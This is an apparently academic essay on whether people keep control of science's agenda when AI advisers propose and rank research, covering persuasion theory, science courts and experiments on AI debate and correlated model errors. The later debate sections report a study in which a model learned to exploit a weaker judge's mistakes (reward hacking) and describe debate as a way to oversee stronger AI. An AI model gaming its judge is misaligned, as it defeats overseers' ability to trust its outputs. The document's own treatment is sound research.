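Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that people can keep control of science's direction even if AI becomes better than them at core scientific tasks. Under their proposal, AI may suggest questions and hypotheses, but the institutions and communities that research affects should set the priorities, and researchers should choose questions within those priorities. For each question, a named researcher must answer for the choice, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject what the AI proposed.

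Heidari and Mohseni also consider an AI that understands human values perfectly. Scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so such an AI might serve the public better than they do. Heidari and Mohseni would welcome its proposals but wouldn't let it decide. They compare it with an AI that can predict an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. Keren made a similar point about Kitcher's ideal, arguing that a decision the public would have made has no authority of its own.

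Heidari and Mohseni admit that nobody can observe whether a person really chose a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first, so they ask for a person who is accountable for the choice. Grant panels and reviewers can't see how researchers reached a decision, but they can ask the researchers to defend it without the AI's help.

This check shows that someone endorses a choice, but not whether they would have chosen differently from a different list. A council member might give good reasons for funding the vaccine after an AI ranked it first, and equally good ones for the battery if the AI had ranked that first. The right to reject proposals has the same weakness, because someone who knows nothing about the alternatives has no grounds for using it.

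The duty to give reasons could still help by making people study. If it raised *E* from 0.1 to 0.4, an adviser who is informed 90% of the time would prevail in 54% of cases instead of 81%. But the effect would be much smaller if people let the AI write their reasons for them.

Heidari and Mohseni describe in detail how they used AI for their own paper. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without it, and decided to call one half of the test "human direction". Anthropic's Claude then checked Heidari's initial list of 18 papers and added about 120 works, each with a synopsis. Heidari used the synopses and the papers' abstracts to decide what to read. Claude also came up with four of the main objections the paper answers, and the wording of the test started as one of its suggestions.

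The paper passes its own test because its authors are named, gave their reasons, could have rejected any suggestion, and published a log of the literature searches. Heidari also had a thesis before Claude suggested anything, which is good evidence that a person set the paper's direction. But nearly nine in ten works on the reading list came from Claude, and nobody can say which objections another assistant would have raised.

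A research council is often in a weaker position because it may have no view of its own until it sees the list. It could write down its preferences before seeing the list, but they would be the untutored preferences that Kitcher distrusts.

### If people set the values and AI does the rest

Another way to divide the work is for people to settle the values and goals, and for AI to recommend the research that best serves those. This is close to what Kitcher's arbitrator does with the wish list. Khosrowi has four objections to this division.

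People often discover their values as research proceeds. Bias in algorithms, for example, became a concern only as machine learning developed, and it changed what researchers in the field worked on. A council that had fixed its weights before then would have given the problem no weight. The council could revise its weights every year, but its earlier choices would affect which new concerns came up. If it had funded only vaccines, it would mostly learn about the ethical problems of vaccines.

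Khosrowi also argues that a system's recommendations can contain values that its users didn't choose and can't easily detect. Developers can't directly measure whether an idea is worth pursuing, so they train systems to predict something they can measure, such as citations or experts' ratings. For example, over a hundred research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found 4,400 ideas from Gu and Krenn's system SciMuse, and Gu and Krenn then trained two other systems to predict such ratings. If a council used these predictions to order its list, it would be applying the tastes of senior scientists at one organisation, whatever values it had agreed on.

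His other two objections are more practical. He sees no obvious way for institutions to make researchers reflect on values first when they can publish sooner by adopting whatever the AI recommends. He also finds that existing systems mostly don't let users ask for recommendations that depend on stated values. He makes a partial exception for Google's Co-Scientist, which accepts a detailed description of a research problem. But the system then reviews its ideas internally over many rounds, and other values could enter during that process without users noticing.

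The last objection is getting weaker, because anyone can now tell a general-purpose language model that they care most about remote villages. The model will probably take this into account, but the user still can't see what else affected the ranking. I put most weight on the problem of undetected values, since it remains even if people agree on their own values and have plenty of time to reflect.

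### An adviser without goals

Some of these worries come from thinking of the AI as an agent pursuing a particular result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes an alternative, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that answers, explains and predicts without pursuing goals by acting in the world. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. Both parts account for their uncertainty. The similar term "AI Scientist" means nearly the opposite in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), where it refers to an agent that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and revises its theories.

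A non-agentic adviser would avoid several of the dangers described so far. It would have no favourite project, and so no motive to hide the battery or keep the deliberators ignorant. It also wouldn't plan a series of proposals to lead a council step by step to a preferred result, as the proposer in Ali and colleagues' model does. Its estimates of uncertainty would be useful to Kitcher's arbitrator.

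Even so, it could largely determine what a council funds. In the three-line example, suppose an official asks a perfectly accurate system with no goals to name the best project. Its answer depends on what "best" means. The answer is the dark-matter study if "best" means most likely to succeed (0.50), the vaccine if it means the one people want most (a weight of 60), and the battery if it means the highest expected benefit (20 points).

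The training data and the ranking also affect the result. King points out that people generally choose a predictive model's problem, data, input and output formats, and measure of success. If the data contain nothing about batteries, the system may not suggest one. If it finds 300 good projects and the screen shows ten, most of the others may never be considered. The system's forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, as when the council in the earlier case refused to fund the battery because its adviser forecast failure.

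None of this counts against Bengio and colleagues' main aim of reducing the risk that AI agents will act against people's interests. An adviser that doesn't scheme is much better than one that does, but someone still has to tell it what to look for, and that person may favour a particular project.

### Developers, operators or nobody

Suppose a recommender leaves the battery off its list. To find out who had power over the omission, one can ask who could have prevented it. The developers could have included more papers on energy. The ministry official who operated the system could have asked for the highest expected benefit instead of the best chance of success. The council could have asked what was missing, if anyone had thought to ask.

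Developers affect every council that uses their system but may know nothing about any particular one. An operator usually affects only one council but can steer it toward a specific result. An official who wants the dark-matter study needs only to find wording that makes the AI list it first, and can then present the AI's answer to the council as independent advice. Heidari and Mohseni worry more about developers. They point out that scientists may come to depend on AI from a handful of companies. The way those companies build their systems would then favour some research questions over others, even if nobody there intended to influence science policy.

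Sometimes nobody decided to leave an option off the list. The developers may have used every paper they could find, the official may have asked a sensible question, and the battery may be missing because funders turned down battery projects decades ago. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, warn of blind spots like this, where AI leaves part of science unexplored because of hidden biases in its design or badly chosen objectives. The system then strongly influences the agenda, but nobody is using it to get what they want.

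If developers learn in March that their system rarely suggests research on batteries, and they could fix the problem by April, leaving it alone in May becomes a decision. Power over an AI's list therefore depends partly on who knows about its faults, and developers and operators will often know before the deliberators do.

### Two disputes over who picks the problems

The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It connects supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), the mission's AI agents are meant to form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret the results and propose what to do next.

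Jeannot argues that the programme lets political and industrial actors capture the scientific agenda. Its priorities include energy, materials, biotechnology, quantum computing and nuclear security, but not climate science. Jeannot attributes the omission to a federal administration that had already downgraded climate research. He also expects the effect to outlast the administration, because once most science depends on this kind of infrastructure, research outside its agenda will be slower, less visible and harder to fund. Kitcher described a similar ratchet for the contraceptive pill.

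On Jeannot's account, people made the most important choice before any AI system suggested a hypothesis. Officials and their industrial partners decided which fields to include, and the AI agents make suggestions within those fields. A physicist who rejects half of the suggestions has real authority over the experiments but no say in whether climate science is on the list of priorities. The evidence of harm is still weak, since Jeannot cites the list but does not count climate projects that lost out. Elected governments have also long set priorities for the research they pay for. Kitcher would probably object less to officials making the choice than to the absence of informed citizens from it.

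The other dispute is about mathematics. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign it, and more than 7,000 people did within a week. The declaration came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

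The medallists accept that AI can now solve important problems but, as 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) reports, they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. A famous problem matters to mathematicians because solving it has usually required a new idea, which others then explain, simplify and eventually teach to students. The medallists call solving problems a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. They complain that companies announce some solutions before anyone has had time to work out what is new in them or credit earlier work properly.

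Mathematicians themselves had made these problems famous, so the companies largely adopted an existing list of options. A company testing a model cares most about whether the problem has been solved, while the medallists care most about what people learn from the solution. The companies have no formal authority over mathematicians, who can still work on whatever they like. But once a company solves a problem, it is no longer open for anyone else, including people who had spent years on it.

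In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, and Nguyen doesn't think this is necessarily a defect.

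An earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration, also tried to protect mathematicians' control over their subject. Harris (2026), who co-wrote it, says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that he wanted to preserve the discipline's autonomy, and that industry publicity gives a distorted picture of its priorities. Autonomy would keep the agenda away from the companies but leave it with the mathematicians, which Kitcher calls internal elitism. Kitcher would want both the companies and the mathematicians to explain to informed citizens why their problems matter.

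A doctoral student at Brown University fears a future in which mathematicians talk mainly to machines and pursue only the directions that language models suggest, according to *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report on the declaration. This could happen even if no company chose those directions.

### How AI differs from human advisers

Human advisers also leave things out, have hidden biases and influence people who trust them. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads the same faults much more widely. Suppose, for example, that 20 research councils each have their own expert, and each expert independently has a 30% chance of overlooking the battery. On average, 14 councils will hear about the battery, and the chance that none will is less than one in a billion. If all 20 councils instead use the same AI system, which also has a 30% chance of overlooking the battery, the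 average is still 14, but there is a 30% chance that no council hears about it.

Each council is equally well advised in the two cases, so none has a reason of its own to give up the AI, even though science as a whole is worse off with it. Jeannot makes a related argument about the value of a scattered agenda, citing discoveries that no central plan had included, such as penicillin and the link between a bacterium and stomach ulcers. In practice the two cases differ less, because human experts who trained together overlook the same things, and councils may use different AI systems. However, Tang and Yang found that different models' ideas overlap considerably.

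AI advisers are also hard to understand, though not obviously harder than people. A council can't directly observe an expert's thinking either, and experts often don't know why an idea didn't occur to them. But a council can at least ask an AI the same question a hundred times with small changes, which an expert wouldn't tolerate.

Heidari and Mohseni see a clearer difference in accountability. When a council depends on a human expert, someone in the scientific community understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. Current AI systems have no reputation to lose, and colleagues can't sanction them. Their developers can answer for them but may be unable to explain why the system ranked one project above another.

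Heidari and Mohseni discuss an opposing view from Ortmann (2025), who argues that relying on AI requires only established reliability. That standard may be enough for short experiments, where a track record soon builds up, but not for judging a field's long-run value. Kitcher's chains of deference also assume that an expert remains the same person, but a company can replace its model between two council meetings, and the new model's judgments may differ from those that earned the council's trust.

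AI's biggest advantage is breadth of knowledge. King describes how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected research linking fish oil to blood viscosity with separate research linking blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had directly connected fish oil with the syndrome. Swanson's work showed that useful hypotheses can go unnoticed because nobody can read all the relevant papers. Language models have learned from papers in every discipline, so they should be well placed to find such connections. But the sets of ideas they produce can still be narrow, as they were in Tang and Yang's study.

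### A longer list and less time to read it

The best argument that AI gives people more control over the agenda is that the lists they get now are often limited. A patient group that wants to suggest research usually depends on whichever scientists will talk to it, and a small council may hear from the same few laboratories every year. An AI adviser could show both options that nobody had mentioned to them, at little cost. Even an incomplete list can increase their control if it adds good options to the ones they already had.

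People had failed to find some of these options themselves. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, which hundreds of researchers had worked on for 20 to 30 years. Krenn and Champion report that the AI found more than a dozen new designs that are more sensitive, at least in theory. Khosrowi describes another case, in which researchers at Imperial College London asked Google's Co-Scientist about gene transfer between bacteria. Its top hypothesis matched a result they had confirmed but not yet published. That hypothesis could only have saved them time, but some of the others led to new lines of research in their laboratories.

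People find it harder to judge options they don't understand. Krenn's team could calculate how sensitive the new detectors would be, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't say what idea made the detectors work. A council could reasonably fund such a detector based on that calculation, but it would have much more trouble judging whether the same idea might be useful elsewhere, or whether a cheaper design would do as well. Krenn and Champion expect humans to remain "strategic leaders" who set the grand directions and divide the resources, but they ask how people can safely validate discoveries they don't understand.

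A longer list also leaves less time for each option. A panel with ten hours can spend half an hour on each of 20 proposals, but only two minutes on each of 300. It will then know less about each proposal and rely more on the order in which the AI presents them. Aghion and Tirole found the same effect in organisations, where an overloaded principal has too little time to become informed and approves many projects that aren't the best for her.

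A medical study suggests that people rely on AI even when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists could see the images themselves and had full formal authority over their ratings. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was correct.

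Council members may hold more firmly to their own views about what research matters than the radiologists did to their readings of mammograms. But the radiologists' mistakes were found by comparing their ratings with known correct ones, and a council that follows a bad ranking has no correct answer to compare its choice with.

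## Using several advisers instead of one

A council that can't check a ranking against a correct answer can still get a second opinion. This matters most when the first adviser has a stake in the result, because such an adviser can greatly influence the council without saying anything false.

### Misleading with true statements

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor must by law report everything the investigation finds, but chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order. To apply the paper's numbers to research, suppose a line of research is feasible with probability 0.3, and the deliberators will fund it if they think the probability is at least 0.5. The adviser wants the money whether or not the research is feasible, and can run a pilot study before they decide.

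The adviser does best with a flawed study whose result is always "promising" if the research is feasible, and is "promising" with probability 3/7 if it isn't. Out of 100 such lines of research, 30 are feasible, and all 30 get a "promising" result, as do 30 of the other 70. Research with a "promising" result therefore has a 0.5 probability of being feasible, which is just enough for the deliberators to fund it, so they fund 60 of the 100.

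| Pilot study | Chance of funding | Chance that the deliberators decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.70 |
| Perfect | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| The adviser's design | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The deliberators know how and why the adviser designed the study, and they reason without mistakes. They still decide correctly no more often than they would have with no study.

The adviser can't raise the probability of funding above 60%. Whatever the study's design, the deliberators' estimates after seeing the result must average 0.3, because their estimate beforehand was 0.3. If they fund the research with probability *q*, and their estimate is at least 0.5 whenever they do, then 0.5*q* can't exceed 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 0.6.

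The deliberators could defend themselves by refusing to fund research unless they thought it had at least a 0.8 probability of working, which would limit *q* to at most 0.375. The adviser would then need a study that wrongly passes only about 11% of infeasible research, and the deliberators would decide correctly 92.5% of the time. But the rule is hard to keep, because they would have to turn down research they thought had a 70% chance of working.

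The model assumes that the adviser can't change or hide the result once it is known. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable where outsiders can see what was planned, as with clinical trials that researchers must register publicly before enrolling anyone. The assumption is much less reasonable for an adviser's opinion of what dark-matter research will be worth in fifty years.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice of that second kind, where the adviser faces no direct penalty for any claim and nobody can check it. An adviser who wants the money in every case will always say "promising", so the deliberators learn nothing from the word. If the adviser's interests partly agree with theirs, the deliberators can learn something, but only in coarse form.

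For example, suppose the right budget for a field could be anything from 0 to 100 million, with every amount equally likely. Only the adviser knows the right amount, and the adviser always wants 10 million more. The adviser can credibly report only whether the right amount is below or above 30 million. The deliberators respond with the middle of the reported range, either 15 million or 65 million. When the right amount is exactly 30 million, the adviser wants 40 million, which is equally far from both, so the adviser has no reason to lie. Any finer report would tempt the adviser to exaggerate. If the adviser wanted 25 million too much, no report would be credible.

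### When a rival helps

Sceptical deliberators may not need a rival adviser. If they know that an adviser ran a pilot study and won't show it to them, they can assume that it went badly. Advisers with decent results will then publish them to avoid suspicion, and only those with the worst results will stay silent. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) argues that this can work when the decision maker is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the adviser wants. Deliberators who have never heard that batteries can catch fire, for example, won't notice that an adviser has left out a battery's fire test.

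Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisers isn't always enough when listeners are less informed. But if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for much of what the listeners don't know, because each adviser has a reason to reveal what the others leave out.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) applies this to the choice of studies. In the pilot-study example, a critic who wants the deliberators to refuse needs to raise only a small doubt, because the "promising" research has an estimated chance of exactly 0.5 of being feasible. A follow-up study that lowers the estimate to 0.49 about 98% of the time, and otherwise proves the research feasible, cuts the chance of funding from 60% to about 1%. The first adviser can respond with another study that exposes a few of the infeasible cases, which lifts the estimate for the rest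 back to 0.5. One of them can always gain by revealing more until everything is revealed. The deliberators then fund the research exactly when it is feasible.

This result requires that each adviser can investigate whatever the other has, in as much detail as they like. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica let advisers see their results privately and choose what to show. More competition still tends to reveal more information, as long as listeners can verify what they are shown. A critic with no laboratory can do little more than point out that the first study was flawed.

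People in a laboratory experiment behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Wu and Ye (2021), in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, found that single advisers chose noisy tests and that listeners followed their suggestions. When two competing advisers took turns revealing information, they revealed more in total.

Adding advisers can also leave the listener worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosing verifiable evidence is a burden to advisers, because each may disclose less in response to the others disclosing more.

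### Rivals who leave out the same thing

If the second adviser also wants the research funded, the flawed pilot study suits both of them and neither has a reason to improve it. Adding three more advisers who want it funded gives the council five who agree, but still none with a reason to improve the study.

Advisers who disagree about every option on the list can still share an interest in keeping another option off it. In the three-line example, suppose a vaccine researcher and a dark-matter researcher argue before the council, and the budget might cover two projects instead of one. Without the battery, the vaccine ranks first with 18 points and the dark-matter study second with 15, so the larger budget would fund both. If anyone mentions the battery, which has 20 points, the vaccine would get money only from the larger budget, and the dark-matter study would get none from either. Both researchers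 are therefore better off if the battery never comes up, even if they correct every error in each other's forecasts.

Honest advisers who trained in the same field can omit the same research directions. Theories of competing advisers mostly assume that the decision maker already knows the options and is unsure only about the facts, so they do little to explain who would suggest the missing directions.

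### Kitcher's record of disagreement

Kitcher's procedure already allows for several advisers, because his arbitrator sees a record of any disagreement among experts, with each expert weighted by past performance. This protects the council against a single adviser who hides a dispute.

Suppose 55% of the deliberators trust a group of experts who put the vaccine's chance at 0.30, and the other 45% trust a group who put it at 0.40. Everyone agrees that the battery scores 20. Kitcher's arbitrator goes with the group that most deliberators trust, so the vaccine scores 18 and the battery wins. If the arbitrator had instead averaged the two estimates, weighting each by the share of deliberators who trust its source, the vaccine's chance would have been 0.345, and it would have won with 20.7. With the record, the council can see that the result depends on how the arbitrator handles the disagreement.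 If it saw only one of these figures, it would think the matter was settled.

Weighting advisers by past performance stops one from winning by bringing in a crowd of unqualified allies, but it also favours fields that have had money. If a council stopped funding batteries ten years ago, battery researchers will have few recent successes and will get little weight, however good their judgment is. Counting groups is risky too, since five groups that all rely on the same dataset may make the same mistake. Kitcher's record covers only the probabilities, so it doesn't show whether anyone wanted to add a project to the list or objected to how an adviser described one.

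Governments haven't always welcomed this kind of candour. *Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the French government asked a committee of engineers in 1801 to choose between two tunnel projects for the Saint-Quentin Canal, the first attempt to get a decision directly from a panel of experts convened for the purpose. The engineers decided they weren't qualified to make the final choice and issued conflicting majority and minority opinions, which enraged Napoleon, then First Consul.

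### Pamuk's science court

In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), reviewed in *Judging the Science*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk defends minority opinions. According to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024), she wants scientific advisory committees to be able to publish one instead of always making a unanimous recommendation. This would show where the science is uncertain and where the members' values affected their advice. Dissenting members could also write that the committee should have considered batteries, which they can't do in Kitcher's record.

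Her more ambitious proposal is a science court, an idea first proposed by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz in the 1960s and 1970s. As Pamuk (2022) describes it in a blog post about her book, scientists on opposing sides of a disputed question would cross-examine one another before a panel of scientist judges. President Ford supported Kantrowitz's plan.

Pamuk replaces the judges with randomly selected citizens. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she gives the example of choosing between strict and less strict COVID lockdowns. Scientists defend each policy and question one another about their evidence. The jurors, who bring their own political beliefs, listen and then choose a policy. Their choice is only advice to the government. This gives citizens a much bigger role than in Kantrowitz's version, because choosing between lockdown policies depends on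 values as well as facts.

Scientists and politicians already argue a great deal, as Undark's interviewer objected, but a scientist can ignore an awkward question in a newspaper or on television. In a court, the other side can ask the vaccine researcher why the pilot study was so easy to pass, and the jury will notice if there is no good answer. Pamuk expects such questions to reveal how uncertain each side's view is.

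Another objection is that a court makes a lopsided dispute look even. If 95 battery researchers put the chance of success at 0.40 and five put it at 0.10, the jury may still hear one speaker for each figure. Kitcher's record would show how many researchers gave each figure, so a court could begin by reading such a record to the jury. It would then have to make sure the jurors kept listening, since the five might be right.

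The two-sided format is a more serious problem for research agendas. Someone must write the question and choose the sides before the trial starts. A court that compares the vaccine with the dark-matter study may examine both thoroughly and never hear of the battery. According to King's College London's summary of the book, Pamuk wants democracies to be able to contest scientists' omissions as well as their assumptions. A court could do this if it let outsiders apply to present a third option, though its staff would have to decide which applications to accept.

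Evidence from real science courts is scarce. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* describes a University of Minnesota course in which students research both sides of an issue, such as federal investment in nuclear power, and argue it before a jury of local volunteers. One juror trusted the information because the students seemed to be impartial experts. This doesn't show that a jury would trust or understand rival scientists whose funding depended on the verdict.

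### AI debaters and human judges

Experiments on AI debate offer better evidence about whether non-experts can choose between rival experts. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, and a less informed person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute when both systems are equally capable.

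In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 human judges. The judges assessed claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read material written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

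| What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate is unlikely to be due to chance. But the judges who read debates started ten points below the others and finished only nine points above them, so the gap between the two methods is less certain than the improvement. And 57.6% isn't much better than tossing a coin, so a council would want more than that before moving 100 million from one field to another.

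Combining several judges' votes after a debate, giving more weight to the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Discussion helped in Druckman and Nelson's experiment when people had read different articles, but here everyone in a group had read the same debate and already knew both sides.

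### Where debate failed to help

Results were mixed when Carro and colleagues used AI systems as judges. Debate improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

They also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates. When all seven were copies of one model, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered switched to it 8.6% of the time. With different models on the panel, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A council that uses one AI system for every member of a jury may therefore have a worse answer after the discussion than before it.

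Earlier studies disagreed about whether debate helps, partly because they gave the judge different information. Carro and colleagues note that debate worked well when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, it didn't reliably do better than letting the judge answer alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps in that harder case. One AI model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the solver. In the other two, it made no difference.

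In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added too little to be worth running. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted, which is the error an adviser with a stake in the outcome wants a council to make. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

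Debate between two advisers should help more with claims that a listener can test, such as whether the vaccine worked in an earlier trial. A judge can check an objection to a computer program by running the program, but deliberators can do little to check an objection to a forecast about dark matter, so they may compare how confident the advisers sound. Debate can't settle how much the deliberators should want a vaccine, because that question has no correct answer for the better debater to defend.

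The debaters also have to be evenly matched. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 study, found this effect in debates on subjective questions. If an AI system's training makes it favour vaccines, a council that has it argue both sides will get a weaker case for the battery. Earlier research had also found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time.

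Balance matters in training as well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed accurate throughout. But unless the researchers also constrained the model and the critic, the critic could learn to exploit the judge instead.

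Theorists have tried to design rules under which honest debaters are sure to win. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that one leading design guarantees good results only on average, and only under a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier work used. An average guarantee is less reassuring for a council making one large decision than for a company checking millions of short answers.

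### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

A council could skip the debate and ask another company's AI system the same question. This helps if the two systems make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

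Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer systems. They asked models which of two responses was better and calculated how many independent judges a group is worth:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and ten models count as ten. If the models always fail together, *ρ* is 1 and ten models count as one.

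| Judges | Number | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Google's Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Small open models with six leading ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from three companies were together worth less than one and a half independent judges. They also gave the best answers in the table, so a council shouldn't choose worse advisers just because their errors are less alike. But it shouldn't treat agreement among the three as three separate confirmations.

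Shared errors matter even more for numerical estimates such as costs. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. If *A* is the variance of the error that all of a model's answers to a question share, and *B* is the variance of the random scatter around it, then the average of *N* answers has an error variance of

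*A* + *B*/*N*.

Asking the same model more often reduces only the part of the error that varies between its answers, and the part the answers share made up about 91% of the total. Averaging thirty answers from the same model therefore typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Using different models helped a little, but no mixture was more accurate than the best model in it. The models all tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so a council that averaged their estimates for a huge telescope might well get a figure that was too low.

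Fortuna and Bertalanič also gave each model the others' answers and let it revise its own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the shared error was as large as before, so an official who watched the estimates converge would have had no reason to trust them more.

The consequences could reach well beyond one council. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuited to the job, though, and good human reviewers would have turned many of them down too. Research proposals could likewise be rejected everywhere if 20 funders screened them with different AI systems.

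### Choosing the second model

Not all measurements show such strong overlap. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the errors of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. The scoring method can also change the result. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies on 41 questions and found an average correlation of 0.43 with one grading method and 0.21 with another. A council relying on the lower figure would expect considerably more benefit from adding a second model.

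Whether a second adviser comes from a different company is a poor guide to how useful it will be. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge. The largest gain came from pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a more decisive one.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to find such pairs in advance. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's text helped a program compress another's. Texts with similar patterns compress well together. The pairs whose text differed most by this measure had about half as much excess overlap in their errors on other tests as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of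 their answers barely predicted the overlap. This is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't prove that making two models write differently would make their errors differ.

How a council uses a second answer matters as much as which model it asks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so voting discarded some correct answers. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, and a user who didn't know the law couldn't have picked them out.

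A council drawing up an option list can combine the two models' lists instead of voting, so the battery gets in if either model mentions it. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of omitting it. If their omissions were independent, the chance of both omitting it would be 9%. If the omissions were as strongly correlated as the errors of the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study (0.56), the chance would be 0.3² + 0.56 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 21%. Nobody has measured that correlation for research options, but the overlap Tang and Yang found between different models' ideas suggests it is well above zero.

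## Testing advisers and opening the option list

Combining two AI models' lists still left about a 21% chance that nobody would mention the battery. A second adviser also doesn't show a council how much the first one's wording or forecasts have swayed it. The council can test for some of these faults directly, though each test takes time or money and misses something.

### Rights over the list

The most direct protection against omissions is to let deliberators change the list. They can have the right to add options, call experts they choose themselves, and reject the whole list and ask for another.

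The right to add options can be worth much more than the right to reject them. In Romer and Rosenthal's work, voters could reject the school board's proposed budget, but the board still got a larger budget than the median voter wanted because nobody else could make a proposal. Rejecting a list of options is more useful if someone else then writes the next one.

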